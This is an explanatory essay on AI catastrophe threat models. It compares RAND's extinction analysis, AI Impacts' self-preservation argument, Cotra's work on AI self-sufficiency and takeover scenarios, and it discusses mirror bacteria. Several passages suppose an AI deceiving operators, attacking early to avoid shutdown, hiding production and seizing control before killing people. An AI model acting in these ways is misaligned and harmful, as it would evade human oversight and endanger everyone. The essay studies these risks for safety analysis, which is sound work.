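# Self-sustaining catastrophes in AI threat models: harms that continue after the AI that started them is gone

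## What makes a harm self-sustaining

A self-sustaining catastrophe is a large-scale harm that continues through its own feedback or replication after the event that started it is over. The idea matters in AI safety because many safeguards work by stopping a machine. An AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) that runs a fraud has to keep finding victims and writing to them. When someone stops the agent, the fraud ends, though the victims may never get their money back. An epidemic, by contrast, continues after the police arrest the person who released the pathogen, because the people already infected are infecting others.

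Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of. They accept that an off switch is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, but it may not stop the process once other people or systems have acted on what the AI produced.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the online *AI Act Documents*, describes something close to this. It lists features that contribute to a "systemic" risk, including chain reactions, a small number of actors who can set off a disproportionate impact, and changes that are "difficult or impossible to reverse". The last feature covers both permanent damage and damage that takes extraordinary effort or time to repair. It doesn't specify what keeps the damage going, but two harms that are equally hard to reverse can need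 quite different responses depending on what sustains them.

### Four kinds of harm

Some harms need upkeep: continued effort by an agent, human or artificial, without which the process would stop. The fraud is one of these.

Persistent damage lasts because its cause decays slowly. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, notes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that some greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The warming they cause continues after releases stop, but the amount of gas can then only fall, because the gas does not make more of itself.

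In a harm sustained by feedback, the effects strengthen their own cause. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which makes it melt faster (Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk, 2025, *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model*).

The remaining kind spreads by replication, and myxoma virus in rabbits is a well-documented example. In June 1952, the owner of an estate in north-western France infected two wild rabbits with the virus, hoping to reduce the number of rabbits on his land. European rabbits had no immunity. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a review of the virus's evolution, recounts how it spread through Western Europe, Ireland and the United Kingdom despite strenuous efforts to stop it. People also spread the virus on purpose, including into Britain in 1953, so replication alone does not explain its whole spread, but it has not needed human help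 to persist since. *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV*, a report on sick hares in Austria, describes the virus as endemic (permanently in circulation) in many European countries, with a form adapted to hares that emerged in Spain in 2018.

| Kind of harm | What keeps it going | Example | What stopping the initiator achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs upkeep | Continued effort by an agent | A fraud that an AI agent runs | Ends the process |
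| Persistent damage | Slow decay of the cause | A long-lived greenhouse gas | Prevents additions; the existing stock decays at its own pace |
| Sustained by feedback | Effects that strengthen their own cause | An ice sheet that sinks into warmer air as it melts | Nothing for the process under way, once the feedback can run alone |
| Sustained by replication | Copies that make further copies | A virus among animals without immunity | Prevents further releases, but not the spread of the first |

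Persistent damage should be treated separately from replication because the two respond differently to a partial clean-up. Removing 90 percent of a long-lived pollutant permanently eliminates 90 percent of the problem, but a population that doubles every generation recovers from a 90 percent reduction in a little over three generations.

Real events can combine these kinds of harm. A greenhouse gas is persistent damage, but while it remains in the atmosphere it also warms the ice sheet, and that warming can continue without upkeep. If an AI caused a large release, the gas could keep warming the ice sheet long after the AI's operators had switched it off.

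### Why self-reinforcing does not mean runaway

Feedback has a reputation for explosiveness that the arithmetic only partly supports. Suppose some push warms the planet by one degree. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, so each degree of warming adds a further fraction of a degree, g. That extra warming adds g of itself in turn, and the rounds make the sum 1 + g + g² + g³ and so on. As long as g is below 1, the sum settles at a finite value:

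total change = initial change / (1 − g)

Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, a review of feedback analysis in the Earth sciences, reaches the formula without the infinite sum. The total change equals the initial change plus g times the total change; collect the terms and the formula drops out. (Roe writes f for the fraction that other climate papers call g, and the literature is a mess on this point.)

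With g at 0.5, the rounds add 1, then a half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2, so the initial change doubles and then stops growing. *FaIR-Weather Feedbacks*, a climate scientist's post about simple climate models, uses this sum to show how warming can be "amplifying, but not runaway". A doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C without feedbacks and, on the best estimate, by about 3 °C with them. That is a factor of 2.5, which puts g for the real climate at 0.6, close to the value in the example.

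In Roe's derivation, the initial push is sustained. If it is removed while g is below 1, the only resting state the equation allows is the original one, so the whole change fades, including the amplified part. A process can therefore reinforce itself without being self-sustaining. Finding a feedback loop in a threat model shows that the loop would make the harm larger than the push alone would, but not that the harm would outlast the push.

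Even short of runaway, the formula gives some grounds for worry, because the total rises steeply as g approaches 1. Moving g from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 2 to 2.5 times the initial change, while moving it from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it from 10 to 20 times. Separate feedbacks also compound. In one of Roe's examples, two feedbacks that would multiply a change by 1.5 and by 2 on their own multiply it by 6 together, because their values of g (one third and one half) add up to five sixths. Someone who studied each loop separately would badly underestimate their combined effect.

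When g reaches 1, the linear sum no longer converges. Each round adds at least as much as the one before, and growth continues until some process outside the equation limits it. *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010), a critique of earlier work that relied on the linear formula near this point, shows that the range of temperatures over which the formula holds shrinks to nothing as g approaches 1. It also shows that the response at 1 is finite when the next term in the expansion is included. An infinite result is a sign that the formula has stopped applying, and it does not predict unlimited growth or where growth would end.

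The value of g can also change. The supporting material for *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) limits its value of g to climates not too different from today's and predicts instability only in very hot or very cold ones. It estimates that approaching either extreme would take a forcing of roughly 10 to 25 watts per square metre, compared with about 4 for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Venus has been through a runaway greenhouse effect, but Earth has not. So a system can damp small disturbances today and still have feedbacks that would make it unstable if it were pushed far enough.

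### The reproduction number

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself from what it finds around it. For a replicator, the counterpart to g is the reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that each case produces. When R is below 1, the arithmetic is the same as for g. If R is 0.5, a hundred infected travellers lead to fifty more cases, then twenty-five, and the outbreak ends after about two hundred cases in total. If R is 2, a single case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth generation.

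An epidemic cannot keep growing forever. As people recover with immunity or die, each case meets fewer people who can still catch the disease, so R, the average number of people each case infects, falls. In the simplest models, an epidemic that starts with R at 2 begins to shrink once half the population is no longer susceptible, although many more people catch the disease while it shrinks.

R, the average number of people each case infects, doesn't measure how fast a disease spreads. Ten generations of infection take a month if each lasts three days and most of a year if each lasts a month, which greatly changes how long responders have to act. Because R is an average, an outbreak can also die out by chance even when R is well above 1. In the standard model, where the number of people each case infects varies randomly around an average of two, this happens to about one in five chains that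 start from a single case.

Replicators stand out in a threat model because they need so little to start. In France, two rabbits infected with myxoma virus were enough to start an epidemic. Many other systems with strong feedbacks stay in the same state after a small disturbance.

### Thresholds, hysteresis and commitment

The state of a system, such as a forest or an ice sheet, is like the position of a ball resting in one of two valleys separated by a ridge. After a small disturbance, the ball rolls back. A threshold is the level of pressure beyond which the system's own feedback moves it to a different state. In the analogy, the ball then rolls into the other valley with nobody pushing it.

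*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a system can move from one stable state to another. Slow pressure can change conditions until the original state is no longer stable. One large shock can push the system into the other state while both are still stable. Or conditions can change so quickly that the system, which has hardly changed itself, is now heading for the other state. An AI that acted once before its operators stopped it could in theory cause the shock. Slow pressure would require either something to maintain it or damage that persists.

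Climate scientists use the term tipping element for a large part of the Earth system that has such a threshold. For Bdolach and colleagues "large" means at least subcontinental in scale, and the change must also have a significant effect on the Earth system. They model each element with an equation that has the two valleys built in:

τ dx/dt = −x³ + x + c

Here x is the state of the element, c is the pressure on it, and τ sets how slowly it responds. With no pressure, the valleys lie at x = −1 and x = 1, and the ridge lies at 0. As c rises, the left-hand valley gets shallower. At about 0.385 it vanishes, and x moves to the right-hand valley. Lowering c back to 0.38 does not return x to where it was, because the right-hand valley still exists. x returns only when c falls to about −0.385, where the right-hand valley vanishes. This property is called hysteresis, and it means that undoing a change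 requires pushing the cause back further than the point where the change began.

The equation also shows that c can cross its threshold before the outcome is decided, though people often treat the two moments as one. If c rises past 0.385 and stays there for a while, x starts to drift to the right, slowly if τ is large. If c then drops back to zero while x is still negative, x returns to −1. If x is already positive by then, it continues to the other valley.

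Commitment is the moment after which no available action prevents the bad outcome. It depends on what people can do as well as on the system. Even after x has passed zero, forcing c far enough below zero would bring the system back, but there may be nobody able to do it. Commitment can also come later than the threshold. Hastings and colleagues give the example of a coral reef that has essentially tipped but may change so slowly that relatively quick action could still rescue it. The same can be true of replicators. A pathogen with R above 1 is past its threshold from the first case, but health workers who find the first few patients may be able to isolate them all.

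### Irreversibility and extinction

"Irreversible" can mean several things. Hastings and colleagues note that many definitions of a tipping point include the condition that reversing the original change does not restore the original state. This condition is fairly weak, because a larger change in the opposite direction may still restore that state. Bdolach and colleagues write of changes that are "effectively irreversible in human timescales", where recovery is possible but takes far longer than any society can wait. The loss of an ice sheet that would need thousands of years to regrow is one example. A change is irreversible in principle when recovery is impossible, as when the last member of a species dies.

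Whether a lost ice sheet could return in ten thousand years matters little to the people living through its loss, but it matters a great deal to claims about humanity's permanent future. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain what would keep preventing recovery.

The size of the catastrophe also needs careful definition. In a RAND report that takes its subject from a US law on global catastrophic risk, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) distinguish events that significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide from events that end in human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki add two permanent outcomes that leave people alive, which are a collapse from which civilisation can never recover and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. A disaster that killed billions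 would not count as extinction if anyone survived. According to Scientific American, a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* gives an estimated fall of 99 percent in Britain's wild rabbit population, yet Europe still has rabbits for the virus to infect. A pathogen that depends on its victims to pass it on tends to run short of them before the last one dies, though this is not guaranteed. A pathogen that also lives in other species, or in soil or water, does not need one human survivor to infect the next.

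Three views of AI risk differ on how far a catastrophe could go without the AI that started it. On the first, it would stop short of human extinction unless an AI kept acting. On the second, a single release of the wrong replicator could be enough to cause extinction. On the third, institutions and machines could carry a crisis forward without anyone steering it. The views also differ on how much time remains once the process has begun, whether anyone can detect it in that time, and what shutting down the AI still achieves.

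## The view that human extinction needs an AI that keeps acting

According to this view, an AI might start a catastrophe, such as an epidemic, that kills billions of people without its further involvement, but some people would survive, and the AI would have to act again to kill them. If it could no longer act by then, because someone had shut it down or its power had failed, humanity would not go extinct.

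Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND made the most detailed case for this view in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). A separate argument, based on self-preservation, is that an AI with long-term plans would have its own reasons not to kill the people who keep it running. People often treat the two arguments as one, but they fail in different circumstances.

### RAND's three scenarios

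The RAND team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they doubted that forecasts of extinction risk, which often fall between 0 and 10 percent by 2100, were much use to policymakers. So they worked out what an AI would have to do to kill every human being through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

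One good counterexample would disprove a hypothesis like this, but failing to find one is much less conclusive, because someone else may think of one the team missed.

Nuclear weapons were the least plausible route to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries hold, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Fires in the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The team looked at several ways AI could lead to nuclear use, including by deceiving the people in charge, and none changed that result.

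The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. It judged that an attack could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that it could spread around the world quickly. But communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would then have to find a way to reach them. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether extinction was likely this way, but wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility".

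The team concluded that speeding up ordinary warming would not kill everyone, since people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the world's annual plastic production by mass, but making it would still be an enormous industrial project to hide. In the report, as quoted by The Sociable, the team calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", while admitting that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

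This result is weaker than Vermeer's article suggests. The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons, remained unresolved for pathogens and may have failed for greenhouse gases. In all three cases, though, the team found that extinction would take a great deal of deliberate effort. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

### Why survivors matter

A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer thinks could revive the species. Something else would have to kill 99.5 percent of those survivors to leave, say, 4,000. A pathogen that reduced humanity to 4,000 by itself would have to kill 99.99995 percent of people.

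Making the disease more lethal would not solve the attacker's problem. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in ten thousand would leave the same 800,000 people alive. They would also be better placed than survivors scattered at random, because they would live in isolated communities with their families, food supplies and skills intact. If one person in ten thousand survived by luck, a town of 50,000 would have five people left, probably strangers to each other. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, sets similarly demanding conditions for extinction. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

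RAND therefore lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win people's help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI missing any one of the four would fail.

The AI needs to be able to operate without human maintainers because it has to go after isolated groups last, when most of the people who run power stations and repair computers are already dead. By then, according to the report, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that relied on human labour would therefore lose the ability to act while some of those groups were still alive.

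The RAND report describes two ways humans could go extinct without an AI that keeps acting. First, a small surviving population could die in a later natural disaster that a larger one would have withstood. The report allows that this risk could be high even if there were enough survivors for the population to recover. Nobody knows how large the risk is. Before farming, the whole species probably numbered a few million at most and lasted a very long time, but those people had grown up knowing how to live off the land.

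The greenhouse-gas scenario, a case of persistent damage, is a clearer exception. Making enough of the gases would take a long time and many factories, but once in the atmosphere they would need no upkeep. If the warming left no habitable refuge, nobody would have to hunt for survivors, and shutting down the AI after the last release would not prevent extinction. The Sociable lists capabilities for this scenario that fit that reading, namely large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the intention to cause extinction. It does not list surviving without maintainers, though that ability is on the report's general list for all three scenarios. The AI would need to outlast its maintainers only if society broke down before production finished.

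The time to intervene is therefore while the gas is being produced. Stopping production halfway would also do a lot of good, because less gas would cause less warming. Vermeer recommends restricting these chemicals whether or not AI ever becomes dangerous.

In its reasoning about pathogens, RAND also assumes that isolation works, as it does against diseases that people catch from one another. But a replicator that lived in soil and water might reach isolated communities without help. This is why the view that a single release can be enough to cause extinction relies on hypothetical organisms such as mirror bacteria.

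Even where the RAND argument succeeds, it concerns extinction alone. In the 99.99 percent example, about 7,999,200,000 people die and the hypothesis stands.

### Why an AI might need people alive

RAND asked what an AI could do. The argument from self-preservation concerns what it would have reason to do. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes the argument in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). The post responds to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which everyone on Earth drops dead within the same second. Humanity would have lost, but the AI would not necessarily have won. The argument has four premises:

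1. The AI has goals that stretch far into the future.
2. It has to keep running to achieve them.
3. Keeping it running takes work that people do.
4. It cannot be confident of doing that work itself once they are gone.

If all four are true, killing everyone now would defeat the AI's own ends.

AI depends on people to run the power plants and make the spare parts. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the kind of chip that most AI runs on, at five to seven years. Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge involved is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. Turchin adds, in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, that an AI needs constant electricity, which humans can live without, and that an AI lacking robots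 that can replace human workers could kill everybody "and itself".

The claim that an AI could not be confident of replacing those workers is much weaker. AI Impacts argues that an AI could be sure it could make chips and run a grid only if it had practised, and that people would notice. An AI that is building its own semiconductor industry should be easier to spot than one that is lying about its goals. An AI could instead persuade or coerce the people with the right skills, but there are many of them all over the world, so this would be harder than winning over a small group.

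But an AI might attack before it was sure it could rebuild afterward, because waiting would also be risky. People might shut it down or build a rival with different goals. Suppose it put the chance of losing everything by waiting at 30 percent, and the chance of failing to rebuild after an early attack at 20 percent. If it cared only about its long-term goals, it would attack early, even if it had never made any chips. The existing chips would last for years, so it would not need a chip factory right away. One commenter on the AI Impacts post makes the related complaint that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions.

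The view also makes the large assumption that the AI has long-term goals. An AI whose only goal is to finish today's task has no reason to protect next year's electricity supply. AI Impacts agrees but replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. That seems right for an AI acting on its own initiative, but it doesn't cover a person who wants mass death and uses an AI as a tool. Such a person supplies the goal, may be able to do the physical work, and may not care about surviving.

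Self-preservation does not prevent accidents either, since an AI cannot hold back from harm it does not foresee. RAND's argument holds up better here, because survivors on a remote island are just as hard to reach whether the first release came from a machine, a terrorist or a careless laboratory. A terrorist group would need members willing and able to keep pursuing survivors after the release, and after an accident nobody would be trying to reach them.

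### How long data centres could run without people

The risk to an AI from losing its workers depends on how soon the machines would stop without them. Nobody seems to have tested how long a large AI data centre can run without staff or deliveries, so any estimate is partly guesswork.

Electricity would probably be the first problem. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, these sites often combine grid power with their own generation, and their backup power typically runs on diesel. Diesel tanks usually hold enough for a few days at most. On-site gas turbines can run longer if gas keeps arriving, but people run the wells and pipelines that supply it. Guesses about how long a power grid would last without operators range from days to months. An AI could make the supply last longer by shutting down most of its own chips and cutting off other users, though sudden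 changes in demand can destabilise a grid.

Data center equipment fails even with engineers on hand to fix it, so recent experience does not suggest that it could run unattended. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that rapid swings in power use are breaking batteries, generators and cooling equipment or wearing them out early. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors still have little insight into how reliable off-grid data centers are.

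A small remnant might do much better than a large data centre. Solar panels can last about thirty years with little attention. If a rooftop panel averages 80 watts over day and night, a chip that draws a kilowatt needs about thirteen of them, plus batteries. A data centre that draws a gigawatt would need more than twelve million. So the argument from dependence is strong against an AI that needs a gigawatt but much weaker against one that can run on a few chips, provided it also has robots good enough to do repairs. Such an AI could scavenge panels and processors from empty buildings while it slowly rebuilt industry. It could also make chips in a simpler, less efficient way than today's companies do, because it would have no competitors.

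Killing the survivors might also take less time than rebuilding an economy. An AI that had to last only until its attack was over could perhaps run on stockpiled fuel and parts. RAND's requirement that an AI work without maintainers is therefore easier to meet than lasting self-sufficiency, and an AI indifferent to its own survival would only have to meet RAND's requirement.

### How many people an AI needs

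In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk at the research organisation METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need the chips it runs on, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots to maintain all of this. Capable software would not be enough, because companies might still employ people to run power plants that AI could run. She argues that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would be "taking themselves down with us".

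AI systems are still a long way from self-sufficiency. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She nevertheless thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and some chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about the physical world.

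Lee's case rests on the limits of robots and the difficulty of replacing human know-how. A robot that breaks down every week cannot replace a human body that works for decades, and machines that do 99 percent of a job still need a person nearby for the rest. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there. Lee also suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will work out the rest by trial and error. She suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware.

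Both might be wrong about the date, but the restraint could weaken long before it. An AI that needs ten million workers cannot coerce or recruit them all in secret. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few thousand, captives or willing defectors might be enough. She would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people it could lose without the AIs noticing. That number would be more useful than a forecast of full self-sufficiency, because it would show how much protection human labour still provides.

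### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that raises awareness of extinction risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that an AI would not start by trying to kill everyone. People who seize power rarely kill all their subjects; they use enough force to make the rest give up. The reply's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, about 0.01 percent, after which the country surrendered. Once in control, the AI could cause extinction by any means and over any period it chose.

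The example leaves out that the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when a German army was already in the country. The occupation also had to be maintained, and it ended in 1945, when that army lost the war. Even so, ruling people takes far fewer deaths than exterminating them.

The Observatory also objects that RAND had no reason to limit a superintelligent AI to three methods, and that an AI without robots could hire people. One unconvinced reader asked for an example of a method that RAND had missed. Another replied that RAND had deliberately studied ways of killing everyone, and that losing control does not make nuclear weapons more effective at that. The Observatory answered that control does make killing easier, because a ruler can set part of a population against the rest, and that the AI would be in no hurry.

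The Observatory makes the stronger argument about how hard extinction would be. In RAND's pathogen scenario, the AI has to hunt survivors while its own power supply fails. After a takeover, people could keep running the power stations while the AI built machines to replace those people. Cotra also thinks AIs could hold power over the world while still depending on people for physical work. But this route to extinction needs the AI to act for longer than RAND's does, perhaps for decades. The Observatory's argument undermines RAND's reassurance, but it doesn't show that extinction could happen with the AI gone.

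Other writers who take AI takeover seriously also tend to describe an AI that keeps acting. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25 percent chance of human extinction within 300 years. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 of those percentage points, as AIs use up or wreck the environment people live in. The takeover itself contributes about 5 points, and AIs wanting to kill people about 4. On average, he expects a takeover to kill around half of all people. About half of those expected deaths come from the cases that end in extinction, and the rest from the remaining cases, in which about 35 percent of people die. All these numbers are guesses from what he calls "low-effort notes".

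Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they think the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects people to fight back rather than die passively while industry expands around them, so he thinks either relatively few people would die or everyone would. *Extinction Attacks* describes a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a biological weapon kills "almost everyone" and drones kill the survivors.

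These writers disagree about nearly everything else, but in all their scenarios the AI stays active until humans are extinct. However, they all start with an AI that has taken over or is trying to, and such an AI would still be active at the end whether or not extinction required it.

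## The view that a single release can be enough

On the opposing view, an AI would need to be active only briefly. If an AI, or a person using one, released a replicator that lived in soil and water as well as in people, that one act might start a catastrophe that nobody could stop. Switching the AI off the next day would make no difference, and nobody would have to hunt down isolated survivors.

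No known organism can do this, and the main candidate, a mirror bacterium, exists only in theory. But people have feared such processes since the first atomic bombs, and some did calculations to check whether their fears were justified.

### Burning air and self-copying machines

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction, which would then spread through the atmosphere by itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that the air would not ignite. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this.

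Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the physics in a 1946 report. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy, which can heat the air around them and cause more fusion. But very hot air also radiates energy, and most of it escapes because the surrounding air is transparent to the radiation. They found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In the least favourable case they considered, the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to the temperature that case required. The reaction would have died out, like a climate feedback with g below 1, even though almost four-fifths of the atmosphere is nitrogen.

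Bomb physicists did make large mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, they calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of its two lithium isotopes would react. Bostrom calls it lucky that they got this calculation wrong rather than the ignition one. An error of the same size, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded the ignition report's margin of 1.6. But that margin rested on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so the ignition calculation was less fragile than the yield calculation.

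Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) examined another fear, that tiny self-copying machines could turn all living matter into more machines. If copying speed were the only limit, a machine that copied itself every 100 seconds would convert the whole biosphere in a little over two hours. But machines carried by the wind from one site would need more than three weeks to reach the other side of the Earth. A shortage of sulphur could also slow the copying by a factor of up to 41.

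The most important limit was heat, because taking living matter apart and building machines from it would warm the planet, and faster copying would warm it more. Freitas estimated that the process would take about 20 months if it ran slowly enough to add only about 4 °C, roughly the warming he thought climate scientists would notice immediately. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could give enough warning in every scenario he examined, and that such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident.

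Freitas also describes a less comforting scenario, in which solar-powered machines floating in the air might take almost two days to dim sunlight by 1 percent, enough for instruments to detect, but only another three and a half hours to block it completely. Growth would then slow because the machines would shade one another. Freitas suggests that sensitive dust monitors could find them much earlier, but his defence also depends on fleets of cleaning robots, which nobody has built.

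### One success out of many attempts

Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. In one of his examples, five moderately skilled people working for a year could make a biological agent that would kill billions if released at a single place. He thinks that if such a technology were discovered, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years unless governments became far better at policing and at cooperating with each other. He leaves open whether any such technology is possible.

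Self-sustaining harm reduces the number of attackers needed to cause a catastrophe. Even if anyone could easily make a nuclear bomb, destroying hundreds of cities would take hundreds of separate attacks, whereas one successful release of a replicator could be enough. If a hundred groups each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 percent.

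The catastrophe can also be unintended. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies with a hidden danger that their inventors discover too late. Igniting the atmosphere would have been an example if the physics had been different. He sets the threshold for devastation far below extinction, at the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

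In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with bombs, germs or computers. He also worries that planning around very unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy. His first point is a good reason to doubt a general trend, but it is less useful for judging a new kind of organism, because there would be no data on its damage until after the first release.

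### What mirror bacteria are

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life mostly uses one form of each. According to RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), DNA and RNA are right-handed and proteins are left-handed. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these opposite forms, and it would feed, grow and divide like any other bacterium.

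Mirror-image bacteria would be dangerous because molecules recognise each other largely by shape, and a mirror-image molecule often fits as badly as a left hand in a right glove. Immune cells detect bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, and many of the enzymes that break bacteria down work only on the natural form. For the same reason, mirror-image bacteria would be less vulnerable to most antibiotics and to the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria.

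*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) describes two main dangers of mirror bacteria. The bacteria could infect people, animals and crops whose defences fail to recognise them. They could also escape the predators that keep natural bacteria in check and spread around the world, possibly causing mass extinctions and ecosystem collapse.

This could happen even if mirror bacteria grew slowly. The fastest natural bacteria can double every 15 to 20 minutes, but their numbers in soil stay roughly steady because other things eat or kill them about as fast as they divide. If a mirror bacterium had enough food and almost nothing killed it, one cell doubling only once a month would become about a billion billion cells in five years, weighing roughly a tonne. By then, the AI that helped to make it might be several generations out of date.

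### Why countermeasures might do little

In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, alongside a longer technical report. Cuéllar and colleagues summarise the expectation that neither containment nor countermeasures would be likely to stop the bacteria from spreading.

Chemists might find a drug that works on mirror molecules and cures some patients. But nobody could give it to every wild animal and plant, or treat all the soil and seawater where the bacteria might live. Patients could also be reinfected once they stopped taking the drug. Biologists might try to build a mirror-image virus that attacks the bacteria, but using it would mean deliberately releasing a second mirror replicator to control the first.

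Heat, bleach and fine filters do not depend on handedness, so they should work on a mirror bacterium as well as on a natural one. Some people might survive for a long time in sealed buildings with filtered air and sterilised food, if they could grow enough of it. But they would have to maintain those buildings indefinitely, while the bacteria outside would need no upkeep. The reverse is true in RAND's pathogen scenario, where the attacker has to keep working and the survivors only have to stay away.

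Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) go further in the full RAND report, writing that the first successful experiment might be the point at which containment becomes impossible. This makes more sense as a claim about knowledge than about the bacteria alone. Once one laboratory had succeeded, others would know that it could be done and might soon learn how. Destroying the first culture would not undo that, so containment could become impossible before anything escaped. If the claim refers only to the bacteria, it seems too strong, because a laboratory could sterilise a single sealed dish.

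### What nobody knows yet

The mismatch that protects a mirror bacterium could also starve it, because much of the food in nature is made of molecules with the wrong handedness for it to digest. Some nutrients, such as carbon dioxide, have no handedness, and an organism that could live on them would avoid the problem. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' summary of a September 2025 workshop, reports that one participant, Douglas Cameron, singled out such cells as potentially dangerous if they reached the environment.

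The two-day workshop in Washington heard 26 presentations, and its proceedings list individual views rather than a consensus. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing. Participants did not know whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments, how they would compete for nutrients, or whether predators could eat them. They also disagreed about how well and how quickly an immune system would respond. Some amino acids of the opposite handedness already occur in living things, so such molecules are not entirely new to nature.

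Nicholas Adams and Lynn Rothschild pointed out that biologists base their estimates of survival on organisms alive today, which descend from the ones that succeeded. The fossil record is full of organisms that failed. A newly built bacterium with no evolutionary history in any natural habitat may compete poorly, even if nothing attacks it.

Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty without making a mirror cell. Joel Schneider and Purvesh Khatri suggested testing the immune response to mirror molecules in animals or in lab-grown tissue. A weak response would strengthen the case that mirror bacteria could cause disease, and a strong one would weaken it. But even a weak response would not show that the bacteria could live in a forest or an ocean.

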